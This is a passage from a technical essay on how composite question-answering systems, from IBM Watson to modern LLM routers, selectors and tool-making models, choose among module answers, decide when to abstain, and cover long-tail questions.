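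The user waited less, but the total amount of computing did not fall. IBM could justify the expense for a televised contest, but the operator of a service with many users would have to pay it for every question.

### A test on other questions

In 2008 the team tested whether the design would work beyond *Jeopardy!* by applying it to TREC's questions, which have a simpler form. Without changes, the system answered about 35% correctly. The team then added components that recognise types of answer and find candidates of those types. These came from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, a system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University. The team also retrained the ranker on TREC questions. Finding and adding the components took a few weeks, and accuracy rose above 60%. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had each scored below 50% on TREC questions.

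In a repeat of the test in 2010, the improved Watson scored 51% before adaptation and 67% after it, nearly the same as its accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues. This time the ranker for TREC questions also started from what it had learned on *Jeopardy!*.

The result supports the claim that builders can add modules to such a system without redesigning it. The old and new components used different lists of answer types, which nobody had to reconcile. However, the team changed the modules and the ranker together, so the totals don't show how much each change contributed. The test was also close to the original task, because the questions in both TREC and the quiz mostly have short factual answers. Watson still needed TREC questions with known answers to reach its best score.

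### The 2011 match and what followed

In February 2011, American television broadcast a two-game Jeopardy! match between Watson and two of the show's most successful contestants, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

The scores overstate Watson's advantage in answering questions. Watson received an electronic signal when the buzzers opened, while its two human opponents had to react to a light, and it could press its buzzer faster and more consistently. It also had separate programs for choosing clues and placing bets. Ferrucci and colleagues had already warned that a few games could not reliably measure how well a system answers questions, so their tests on thousands of clues are better evidence.

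Watson's best-known mistake shows how the ranker could fail. In the category "U.S. Cities", the Final Jeopardy! clue asked for a city whose two largest airports are named after a hero and a battle of the Second World War. Watson answered Toronto with 14% confidence, ahead of the right answer, Chicago, at 11%. The researchers explained that category titles often give only a weak hint about the type of answer, so Watson did not rule out a Canadian city. Treating titles as weak evidence may have helped on most clues, but here the title was decisive. The confidence score was still useful, because Watson would not have buzzed on an ordinary clue with a score that low. Every contestant has to answer Final Jeopardy!, but Watson had bet only $947.

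After the match, the team turned from *Jeopardy!* to commercial uses, which required changes to the selector. A contestant gives one answer and gets no credit for a good second choice. Murdock and Tesauro expected professional users to want a list of five or ten answers with the evidence for each, and warned that a system could find many correct answers and still be of little use if it could not convince people they were correct. Brown and colleagues were by then adapting their tools to help decide which evidence to show.

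IBM's largest effort was in medicine, including advice on cancer treatment, and it went badly. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas ended a pilot project that had not met its goals, and in 2022 IBM sold its Watson Health division to Francisco Partners, an investment firm. IBM executives partly blamed a lack of data, which would have seriously handicapped the original design because its ranker had learned from 25,000 clues with known answers.

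## Selecting among answers, or showing none

Watson's ranker could compare candidate answers on hundreds of features because IBM had built programs to measure them. A language model used as a module usually returns much less, often only text and a confidence score. The selector has to choose an answer using these, the question, and any agreement between the modules.

### Several methods tried on the same answers

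In *Getting MoRE out of Mixture of Language Model Reasoning Experts*, Si and colleagues (2023) tested several ways of selecting among the same four modules. Every module was Codex, an OpenAI language model, with a different kind of prompt. The factual module was given ten Wikipedia passages with each question. The multi-step and mathematics modules were given worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, and the commonsense module generated ten relevant facts before answering. The test used 400 questions from each of 12 datasets, with three datasets for each type of question.

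The modules had very different strengths. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the mathematics module scored 61.8% and the factual module 11.8%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the factual module scored 42.8% and the mathematics module 21.0%. The table shows average accuracy over the 12 datasets.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Most common answer | 43.6 |
| Module chosen at random | 45.3 |
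| Best single module (commonsense) | 49.6 |
| Answer with the highest confidence | 49.7 |
| Trained router that sees only the question | 50.2 |
| Codex picks an answer after seeing 14 examples | 51.4 |
| Module that matches the question's known type | 56.8 |
| Trained selector that sees the questions and answers (MoRE) | 57.6 |
| Perfect choice | 69.9 |

Choosing the most common answer was less accurate than choosing one at random. The trained selector did best, scoring slightly higher than a system that was always given the question type. But the selector has to run all four modules, which takes about four times as much computing as running one.

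### Confidence scores on different scales

A module's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often its answers are right, so that 80% of its answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Scores from two modules are comparable only if both are calibrated. Suppose a search program's answers with a score of 0.9 are right 60% of the time, and a route planner's answers with a score of 0.7 are right 85% of the time. A selector that takes the highest score will choose the search program's answer, although the planner's is more likely to be right.

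For language models, the score is often the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. This probability depends on more than whether the answer is right. A long answer usually has a lower probability than a short one, because each additional word multiplies the total by another number below 1. If the same answer can be phrased in several ways, the model also divides the probability among them.

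Si and colleagues found that choosing the answer with the highest confidence score was barely more accurate overall than always using the commonsense module, even though all four modules' scores came from the same underlying model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, this method got 47.6% right, while the commonsense module alone got 78.4%. The other modules must often have given wrong answers higher scores than the commonsense module gave correct ones.

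Developers can put the modules' confidence scores on one scale by recording how often each module is right at each level of confidence, then converting its scores to match. To do this, they need questions with known answers for every module. They may also have to repeat the process if users start asking different kinds of questions.

### Counting votes

A majority vote needs no confidence scores, but the system has to recognise when two answers are the same. The vote in the table grouped answers only if their text was identical. When asked where the body mainly absorbs food, two modules answered "small intestines", while the mathematics module wrote a full sentence naming the same organ. A simple count would treat these as different answers. Watson avoided this by merging equivalent answers first.

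More seriously, specialist modules that are weak in a subject can outvote the one that is strong in it. On GSM8K, voting scored 26.5%, less than half of what the mathematics module scored alone.

Voting works better among modules of similar ability, or among repeated attempts by one model. But *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) shows that the accuracy of a majority vote approaches a fixed limit as attempts increase, and that this limit depends only on how often the model gives each answer. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote.

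Weighting each vote by a quality score can change which answer wins. If the right answers in this example score 0.8 on average and the wrong ones 0.5, the right answer's weighted vote is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the wrong one's is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The same paper shows that weighting raises the limit as long as the scorer gives right answers higher scores on average.

### Weighting each module's vote

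The weights can also come from the router. In Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRouter*, the router decides how much each module's vote should count for a particular question:

*score of an answer = sum of the weights of the modules that gave it*

Suppose one module has a weight of 0.5 and answers "North Korea", while two others have weights of 0.2 and 0.15 and answer "Iran". North Korea wins by 0.5 to 0.35, although more modules answered "Iran".

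The system has 24 modules, each pairing one of four language models with one of six ways of using it, such as reasoning step by step or having several copies debate. For each question, software builds a graph from the question and its accompanying text. The graph has points for the question, each module, and the names, dates and numbers in the text. Its links show which names, dates and numbers the question mentions, how they relate to one another in the text, and which ones each module identifies as relevant. A neural network passes information along the links, then gives the modules weights that add up to 1.

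To train the network, the researchers ran every module on each training question and measured how well its answer matched the correct one. They converted these results into target weights, so that better answers received larger shares, and trained the network to reduce this loss:

*L = Σ t(a) × log[t(a) ÷ r(a)]*

Here *t(a)* is the target weight for module *a*, *r(a)* is the weight the router gives it, and the sum covers all 24 modules. The loss is zero when the two sets of weights match. Training on the whole set of weights lets the router learn which modules are nearly as good as the best one, which matters when several modules vote.

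The table gives F1 scores, which here measure the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. The first two datasets contain compound questions.

| Method | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.1 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 50.2 |
| Best single module | 74.9 | 68.7 | 62.9 | 59.3 |
| AgentRouter, all 24 modules | 74.9 | 70.5 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
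| AgentRouter, top five modules | 77.0 | 69.2 | 68.1 | 59.1 |
| Perfect choice | 93.0 | 90.7 | 81.4 | 71.8 |

Weighted voting beat majority voting on all four datasets. With all 24 modules, it also beat the best single module on three datasets and tied with it on the fourth, but it scored 8 to 20 points below a perfect choice among the modules' answers. Restricting the vote to five modules improved results on two datasets and worsened them on the other two.

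The learned weights did not always transfer to other questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the router on TriviaQA, a set of single-fact questions, and tested it on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of compound questions, its F1 score fell by 29%. A router trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA lost only 2% on HotpotQA, which also contains compound questions.

### Training a selector to read the answers

AgentRouter sets its weights without reading the candidate answers. Puerto, Şahin and Gurevych (2021), in *MetaQA*, trained a selector to read the question and all the answers together. It uses modules trained on 16 datasets, and works as follows:

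1. Each module answers the question and gives a confidence score.
2. The system puts the question and the answers into one input, with a marker before each answer that also carries its confidence score.
3. A language model reads this input and estimates how well the question fits each module's training data, much as TWEAC does.
4. A small network combines this estimate with what the language model has extracted from each answer, and scores the answers.

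The third step favours the module that specialises in the question's subject, but the fourth can override this preference. Asked who the film character Rocky Balboa works for as an enforcer, the module trained on questions about films answered "Adrian", while one trained on news articles correctly answered "Tony Gazzo". MetaQA chose the correct answer. On this set of film questions, it chose the film module only 43% of the time and scored 51.2, while TWEAC scored 44.3.

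MetaQA beat TWEAC by an average of 2.2 points over the 16 datasets and beat a majority vote by 8.4. Its average was within 0.1 points of the score for always calling the module trained on the question's own dataset, even though MetaQA wasn't told which dataset that was. However, this average combines a large gain on the film questions with losses on several other datasets.

MetaQA needed about 10,000 training questions per dataset, roughly a sixth of what a comparable general model needed to learn to answer the questions itself. It needs fewer because it only has to recognise when an answer fits a question. Once the modules have finished, it chooses an answer in about 0.05 seconds.

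MetaQA's advantage over voting disappeared on unfamiliar questions. When Puerto and colleagues removed a dataset from the selector's training, along with the module trained on it, a majority vote scored 0.6 points higher than MetaQA on average. A trained selector may therefore need new examples whenever the system has to answer a new kind of question.

MoRE's selector is simpler. It is a random forest, which combines many decision trees that each apply a series of simple tests. The tests can use the type of module, the length of the question, whether it contains numbers, the confidence score, and how many modules gave the same answer. The researchers trained the selector on only 1,200 questions, 100 from each dataset. At least one module answered correctly on 69.9% of the test questions, and the selector picked a correct answer for about 82% of those.

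### Language models as judges

A general language model can select an answer without this training. When Si and colleagues gave Codex 14 examples and asked it to pick among the four answers, it scored 51.4%, higher than any module alone but 6 points below the trained selector.

A judge's own mistakes can affect its choices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) graded models against another model's answers. This judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underestimated stronger models because it rejected right answers to questions it got wrong. Judges also tended to overestimate the accuracy of models from their own company.

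A judge that only compares the candidates with its own answer adds nothing to that answer. To improve the system, it must be better at recognising right answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) compares this advantage to the difference between recognition and recall in human memory. Much work on self-correction assumes that language models have this advantage, but *The Future of Facts* cites an earlier study that found none when the model Qwen-2 answered Natural Questions. *The Future of Facts* argues that the advantage exists for facts but the earlier test did not reveal it.

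### Picking an answer or writing a new one

A selector can only return an answer that a module has already written. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that such a system may assess each candidate in detail but uses the assessments only to rank the candidates. Merging removes this limit by having a language model write a new answer from the candidates, as MedRouter's generator does.

Merging is most useful when each module has part of the answer. A website may be slow because of its content delivery network, its internet connection or its own software, and Tencent's system has different modules for such causes. Zhao and colleagues had a language model combine the modules' replies, with help from a search of the company's documents. People preferred the combined reply to one from a randomly chosen module, especially for troubleshooting. But random choice is a weak baseline, and the test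 didn't compare merging with a good selector.

Short factual answers leave less to combine, and rewriting can spoil a correct one. Zhang and colleagues also tested LLM-Blender, which ranks the answers and merges the best ones. It had a lower F1 score than a majority vote on three of their four datasets. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouter*, found that splitting a question among several models and combining the results did not consistently beat picking one model. The extra rounds often added cost and repeated information, and any benefit depended on how capable the model doing the splitting and merging was.

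A merged answer can also hide a disagreement. If the route planner estimates 3 hours 50 minutes to Bristol and an old travel page gives 3 hours 20 minutes, neither source supports a reply of "about three and a half hours". A system that merges answers should therefore keep the originals so the user can check them.

### When the right answer is there but not chosen

Researchers call the distance between a selector's accuracy and perfect choice the generation-verification gap. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines it for a set of K candidates:

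*gap = share of questions with at least one right candidate − share for which the system selects one*

Most studies of answer selection use many attempts by one model instead of answers from different modules, but the problem of choosing among them is the same. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reported that a DeepSeek model solved 56% of the software problems in SWE-bench Lite at least once in 250 attempts, up from 15.9% with one attempt. More attempts directly improved results when software could check the answers automatically. Without such checks, majority voting and models trained to score answers stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

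Later work also found a gap between the best available answer and the one a model selects. *From Reproduction to Replication* (2025) tests how well models can write code for research experiments. GPT-4o scored 35.3% on its first attempt and 48.2% when the best of five attempts was chosen using the benchmark's tests. When GPT-4o chose the attempt itself, its score fell between the two.

Generating more candidates can widen the gap between how often they include a right answer and how often the system selects one. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that 16 attempts at a set of hard geometry problems included a right answer 68.9% of the time, but the selection method chose one only 38.0% of the time. That gap of 30.9 points was up from 22.5 with eight attempts. Voting did especially badly when the right answer was rare. If only one attempt was correct, the main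 voting method selected it 4.9% of the time, compared with 14.8% for choosing the single best-scoring attempt. Trained verifiers, critics and combinations of methods helped somewhat but left most of the gap.

Some of these correct answers may have been impossible to identify from their reasoning. A critic model checked the reasoning for a sample of correct answers and rejected most of it. People reviewed 20 of the critic's verdicts and agreed with all of them. An answer reached by faulty reasoning still counts towards coverage, though a careful selector has good reason to reject it.

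*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) separates three causes of failure in a test where a small model wrote programs and also wrote tests to choose among them:

- The selector may make poor use of the test results. A better selection rule can fix this.
- The tests may not distinguish right programs from wrong ones. Even with the best possible use of the results, accuracy was between 5.4 and 18.6 points below perfect choice on four benchmarks.
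- There may be no right program to choose. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this was true of 57% of the tasks even after 500 attempts.

Builders of a composite system can make the same distinction before deciding what to improve. If a route planner and a travel page disagree and the selector has no data on the page's age, adding that data would help more than improving the voting formula.

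### When modules make the same mistakes

Voting and agreement help most when modules fail on different questions. Suppose three modules are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so a majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the modules always fail together and give the same wrong answer, the vote is right 70% of the time, the same as one module.

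Shared mistakes do even more harm when the system uses agreement to measure confidence. Suppose the three independent modules answer four-option questions and pick a wrong option at random when they fail. All three then agree on a wrong answer only 0.3% of the time, so a unanimous answer is 99% likely to be right. If the modules always make the same mistakes, every answer is unanimous and 30% of them are wrong.

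Kim and colleagues measured how often language models choose the same wrong answer. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On the second, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

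Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published link between them. A developer therefore can't ensure independent answers only by using models from several companies.

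These figures may overstate the problem for open questions, which have many more possible wrong answers. Many models pick the same plausible wrong option, and a mistake in the answer key would make accurate models appear to fail together. The figures also measure agreement only on questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both fail.

In the example with three modules, this second kind of agreement affects the 18.9% of questions that only one module answers correctly. If the two wrong modules agree, the system selects their answer. If they differ, it can pick one of the three answers at random and be right a third of the time. These random picks raise total accuracy to 82.6% if wrong answers match a third of the time, and to 80.9% if they match 60% of the time. Accuracy drops more when modules fail on the same questions than when their wrong answers match.

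A vote among models can look decisive and still be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of the models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, depending on the question.

Modules that work in different ways offer better protection against shared errors. A calculator and a language model are unlikely to make the same arithmetic mistake if the calculator gets the right numbers. But if the language model extracts the numbers for the calculator and also works out the sum itself, one misreading can make both answers wrong in the same way.

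### When an answer is worth showing

The selector also has to decide whether its best candidate is good enough to show. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrated the value of good confidence scores with two imaginary systems that can each answer 40% of questions correctly, or 400 out of 1,000. The first system has perfect confidence scores, so if it answers only the 500 questions with the highest scores, it gets all 400 right answers and its precision is 80%. The second system's scores are meaningless, so its precision is still about 40% when it answers only 500.

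Where to set the cut-off depends on what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right, *b* the benefit of showing a right answer and *c* the cost of showing a wrong one. If abstention has a value of zero, then:

*expected value of showing the answer = pb − (1 − p)c*

The system should show the answer when this is above zero, which means:

*p > c ÷ (b + c)*

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, the cut-off is 3 ÷ 4, or 75%. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the system should show it. At 70%, the value is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so it should show nothing. On an ordinary *Jeopardy!* clue, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so the cut-off is 50% if one ignores the effect on the other contestants.

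These penalties can make an apparently good system harmful. The earlier example system answers about 72% of questions correctly. If it shows wrong answers to the rest, its average value per question is 0.72 − 3 × 0.28 = −0.12, which is worse than showing nothing. With the same modules and perfect confidence scores, it would show only the right answers, and its average value would be 0.72.

Abstention may have a value of its own. If the system can pass the question to a person, and doing so is worth *v* on average, the cut-off becomes *(c + v) ÷ (b + c)*. With *v* at 0.2, the cut-off rises from 75% to 80%. If abstention leaves the user with no other source of help, *v* is negative and the cut-off falls.

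The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate. If a module gives answers a score of 0.8 but gets only 60% of them right, the system will show them and lose an average of 0.6 on each one. A score that only ranks answers well can still be useful, but developers have to find the cut-off by testing different values on questions with known answers.

### How well systems abstain

Agreement between modules made abstention much more effective in MoRE. Si and colleagues kept the system's chosen answers the same and compared three scores for deciding which to show. The net score in the table gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstention, averaged over all questions and multiplied by 100.

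| Score used | Share answered at 80% precision (%) | Share answered at 90% precision (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's confidence | 32.4 | 12.4 | 17.5 |
| Selector without agreement between modules | 26.6 | 12.8 | 22.9 |
| Full selector | 45.9 | 34.3 | 33.4 |

A system that showed every answer would have a net score of 15.2, which is the 57.6% of answers that were right minus the 42.4% that were wrong. Using Codex's own confidence to decide which answers to show raised the score by only about 2 points, while using the full selector raised it by 18. Perfect confidence scores would have given 57.6. The shares answered are the largest that any cut-off could achieve on the test questions, so a developer who has to choose the cut-off in advance may do slightly worse.

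If a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong one subtracts 3, showing every answer would lose about 0.70 points per question. The full selector would gain about 0.09 points per question at 80% precision and 0.21 at 90%, even though it answers fewer questions at 90%. The gain is smaller at 80% because a group of answers with that average precision can include many that are less than 75% likely to be right, and each answer below that cut-off lowers the expected total.

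Other designs, such as MetaQA, always return an answer, even when every module is wrong. Every module was wrong on an average of 18% of questions across six datasets where the answer is a passage from a text, and on 47% of the film questions.

A cut-off on confidence also may not catch questions that need clarification before they can be answered, such as one about a journey that leaves out the destination. If several modules assume the same popular destination, their answers will agree and the selector's confidence will rise. Liu and colleagues found that models in 2026 still had trouble with such cases. A separate check for missing information is therefore useful even in a system with well-calibrated scores.

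### Showing several answers

When no single answer is likely enough to show alone, a system can also show several and let the user choose. Suppose two different candidates have probabilities of 45% and 40%. Neither reaches a cut-off of 75%, but there is an 85% chance that one of them is right. Showing both helps if the user can easily check them. A user who can only guess has at most a 45% chance of choosing the right answer.

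Showing several answers also makes sense when a question is ambiguous. Someone who asks how long it takes to get to Bristol may want the time by car or by train, so a system can give both times, clearly labelled.

Si and colleagues tested whether extra information helps people judge an answer. They asked 20 people to decide whether MoRE's final answers were right. Half saw only the question and the answer, and the others also saw each module's answer, score and a short description of its speciality.

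| | Final answer only | All answers and scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements (%) | 57.0 | 67.5 |
| Right answers accepted (%) | 75.0 | 89.4 |
| Wrong answers rejected (%) | 36.8 | 43.8 |
| Confidence when mistaken (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Minutes for 20 questions | 15.0 | 13.2 |

People who saw the additional information made better decisions in less time. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and were more confident when they were mistaken. The extra answers mainly helped them trust correct answers.

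Participants sometimes noticed possible errors that the selector missed. The selector accepted an answer that dated the discovery that the sun is the centre of the solar system to the 17th century, but one participant thought this was too late and suspected that the name "Kepler" in the question had misled the system.

In another case, the question was which of two documentaries was filmed first. Only the module for multi-step questions was right, and the other three agreed on the wrong film. The selector abstained, but a participant accepted the wrong answer because three modules had given it. The participant had not recognised that the question needed several steps. The three modules were also all versions of Codex, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it appeared.

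## Questions for which no module exists

In the example system, 150 of every 1,000 questions have no module that can answer them. IBM's researchers counted how many kinds of answer *Jeopardy!* clues ask for, and their counts show why writing more modules soon stops helping.

### IBM's count of answer types

Ferrucci and colleagues took a random sample of 20,000 clues and recorded the word in each that gives the type of answer, such as "country" or "film". They found 2,500 types, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. About 12% of the clues had no such word. One of these described a kind of embroidery but used only "it" for the answer, so Watson had to infer from the rest of the clue that "crewel" was a type of needlework.

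A distribution like this has a long tail, meaning that a few types are common and a very large number are rare.

The researchers found the same problem with databases. Freebase, a large collection of facts, stores relations such as which places border each other. When they looked for these relations in 20,000 clues, no small group was much more common than the rest. Even a program that reliably detected the most common ones could help with at most about 25% of the clues, and detecting each rarer relation would add very little. Clues also express the same relation in many ways, which helps explain why Watson could look up fewer than 2% of answers directly.

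The number of answer types is only a rough guide to the number of modules a system needs. Two clues about countries may need different databases, while one text search program can find countries, films and kinds of embroidery. IBM mostly relied on broad programs of this kind, which could use existing texts without anyone preparing data for each type. Rare answer types are therefore a greater problem for narrow modules, such as those in Vaniver's proposal, than for a document reader.

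Some rare question types still justified special treatment. Puzzles made up only 2% to 3% of clues, but they usually filled a whole category of five, so a contestant who missed them all could lose the game. One kind asks for two words that rhyme, such as "soccer locker" for the place where Pelé keeps his ball. Others involve Roman numerals or Scrabble scores.

IBM and the producers of Jeopardy! agreed to leave out clues whose rules the host has to explain. In one such clue, "Vain" stood for Virginia and Indiana, whose postal abbreviations are VA and IN. Builders can't prepare a module for a rule invented for a single game.

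### What each new module adds

The counts allow a rough estimate of how quickly the benefit of new modules falls. If the 200 most common types cover half of the clues, each covers 0.25% on average. Another 12% of clues have no stated type, so the other 2,300 types share the remaining 38%, or about 0.017% each. Out of 100,000 questions, a module for an average common type would receive 250, and one for an average rare type about 17.

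Suppose each module is right 90% of the time, the router succeeds 94% of the time and the selector succeeds 90% of the time. Then about 76% of the questions of each type get a right answer, or 190 questions of the common type and 13 of the rare type.

The router may also send a new module questions that other modules should answer. If the system loses 20 correct answers in every 100,000 questions each time a module is added, a module for a common question type still brings a net gain of 170 correct answers, but one for a rare type brings a net loss of 7. Builders would then do better to stop adding modules before they reached the rare types.

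Real systems can lose far more than this if they show a language model every tool at once. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell to 34.5% as a catalogue grew from 30 to 240 tools. With a smaller set of tools chosen for the task, accuracy stayed at 53.8% or above. Better tool selection reduces the accuracy lost to a large catalogue, but a module for rare questions would still seldom be used.

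### What a fallback model can and can't fix

The usual remedy is to send the remaining questions to a general language model as a fallback. The accuracy of the whole system is then:

*accuracy = u × m + (1 − u) × g*

Here *u* is the share of questions that go to specialist modules, *m* is the system's accuracy on those questions, and *g* is the general model's accuracy on the rest. If the specialists take half of the questions and get 90% right, and the general model gets 60% of the others right, overall accuracy is 75%. Perfect specialists would raise it from 75% to 80%, while a general model that scored 80% would raise it from 75% to 85%.

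On questions that no module covers, the composite system is only as good as its general model. Developers have to measure *g* on the questions that the model will receive. These may be stranger or harder than average, so an ordinary test could overestimate *g*.

A fallback model also reduces the value of every new module, because the module now helps only where it does better than the general model:

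*gain = share of questions the module takes × (module's accuracy − general model's accuracy)*

If we ignore routing and selection errors, a module that is 90% accurate on 17 rare questions would add about 15 correct answers to a system with no fallback. If the system already falls back on a general model that answers 60% of them correctly, the module adds only about 5. If the general model also reaches 90%, the module adds none. Modules remain useful only when they supply something the general model lacks, such as today's weather or a company's private records.

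Karpas and colleagues called the fallback safe because it means every question can be routed. But the user may now get a fluent wrong answer where the system proposed in 2012 would have given none, unless the selector detects the error and abstains.

### The claim that writing tools needs general intelligence

Vaniver thought that an AI able to write the missing tools would need general intelligence, because it would have to understand the questions. Vaniver also considered such a program difficult and dangerous to build.

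When no tool exists for a question, a program might write one. To do so, it has to work out what the question asks and find a method that answers it. The missing tools could concern any subject, and a program that can write them for every subject already has the broad ability that the collection of narrow tools was supposed to make unnecessary.

Researchers could not properly test this claim in 2012, but language models that write computer code have since made it possible.

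### GPT-4 as a tool maker

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote the tools and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much, used them.

For each of six tasks, GPT-4 received three solved examples and wrote a Python function to solve them. It then converted three more solved examples into calls to the function and checked the results. If the results were right, GPT-3.5 received the function along with these calls as examples of how to turn a question into arguments.

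One task gives clues about the order of five objects. GPT-4 wrote a function that tries all 120 possible orders and keeps one that satisfies all the clues. GPT-3.5 only had to translate the clues into conditions for the function. The table shows accuracy on new questions, in percent. Without tools, the models saw worked examples of step-by-step reasoning for the first four tasks, and examples with no reasoning for the last two.

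| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with GPT-4's tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking objects that people swap | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing brackets correctly | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
| Sorting words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

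With the tools, the cheaper model beat GPT-4 working alone on four of the six tasks.

Writing the tools took more ability than using them. GPT-3.5 wrote working tools in all five attempts on brackets, sorting and remainders, but failed in all five on each of the other tasks. Its functions often worked only on the examples it had seen. GPT-4 succeeded in at least three of five attempts on every task.

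Even so, a model needs some ability to use a tool. Cai and colleagues gave GPT-4's meeting function to several older models. The largest original GPT-3 model scored 62.9% with it, and the smallest scored 0%.

The design also includes a dispatcher, which decides whether an existing tool fits each new question. If none does, a strong model or a person answers the question, and the system saves the question until it has enough similar ones to write a tool for them. GPT-3.5, acting as the dispatcher, decided correctly about 96% of the time, but the test used only a few clearly different tasks, so a real mixture of questions would probably be harder.

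### Tools for warehouse alarms and science problems

Amazon has used a similar division of work in a warehouse. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses alarms on a loading dock by following a written procedure with 44 checks. For example, before it shuts down a robot with a faulty suction cup, it checks whether the remaining equipment can handle the flow of packages.

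A strong language model wrote one tool for each check. It received the text of the procedure, records of another model answering three cases from live data, and a set of cases with known answers. Each tool returned "true", "false" or "no data". If a tool got any case with a known answer wrong, a model diagnosed the errors and the strong model rewrote the tool, for up to three rounds.

The researchers then tested each tool on new cases, usually nearly 200 per check, and passed it only if it got every one right. The best tool maker, GLM-4.7, produced a passing tool 94.5% of the time, but only 75.7% of the time when given just the text of the procedure. A smaller model, GLM-4.7 Flash, reached 65.8% with the full process.

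Most of the remaining failures came from four checks. Three had unusual cases that neither the procedure nor the known answers covered, and the fourth was ambiguous about which period to average over. In a separate run with Claude Opus 4.6, clearer instructions and additional cases raised the success rate to 99.9%. The tool makers could write the code but could not reliably guess what the procedure was meant to do.

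Smaller models then used the tools to diagnose 1,500 past alarms. Qwen3 32B had an error rate of 1.8% with the tools, down from 2.8% when it wrote new code for every check, and GLM-4.5-Air's fell from 1.7% to 0.8%. Both models were already right more than 97% of the time without the tools, so the tools made their answers more consistent but let them answer few questions they couldn't answer before. The system still writes code when a tool fails or is missing.

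Lu, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Tools* that nobody can prepare every function that scientific problems will need, so their system starts with an empty library. It divides a problem into operations and searches the library for a function that matches each one. If nothing is similar enough, a language model writes a new function. The system checks that the code is valid, runs and suits the scientific field, then stores the reusable parts.

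The researchers used this method to build a library of 925 functions for 1,590 problems in physics, chemistry, mathematics and materials science. That is more than one function for every two problems, which suggests that scientific calculation has a long tail too. They report higher accuracy than earlier systems that write tools.

Lu and colleagues kept a function in the library only if it had helped produce a known right answer. A system in use can't make this check on a new question because it has no known answer, and a function with the wrong formula can still run without errors.

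### When models write their own instructions

In other experiments, language models write skills, which are folders of instructions for a class of tasks, sometimes with programs. Skills are therefore only partly modules, but the experiments test the same ability to prepare for questions in advance.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model read each task and write a skill for it without solving the task. A fresh copy of the model then attempted the task with that skill. *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) compares model-written and human-written skills on financial tasks. *SkillEvolver* (2026) adds a stage in which the system tries out its skills and revises them. The table gives success rates in percent, except for the financial tasks, where it gives the average score multiplied by 100.

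| Test | No skill | Model's first version | Model's version after trials | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | – | 61.2 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | – | 66.5 |
| Li and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | – | 60.8 |
| *Knowledge or Calculator?* | 36.6 | 37.1 | – | 52.8 |
| *SkillEvolver* | 29.9 | 33.9 | 56.9 | 43.6 |

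Skills written by people helped in every test, while those a model wrote in one go made little difference or did harm. In the financial tests, the human-written skills helped most with building investment portfolios, where they raised the score by 27.8 points, compared with 5.4 for analysing companies. The portfolio skills included tested programs and exact instructions for the inputs.

The harm that Li and colleagues found had several causes. In 10 of the 12 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Gemini that they examined in detail, the model never opened the skill. In one of Claude's failures, the model used up the attempt writing the skill and never produced an answer. Another skill wrongly stated that a scanned object's measurements were in millimetres, which made the calculated mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The human-written skill included a warning against this assumption, although the benchmark's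 makers later accepted millimetres as well. The low scores therefore result partly from how the experiment delivered the skills.

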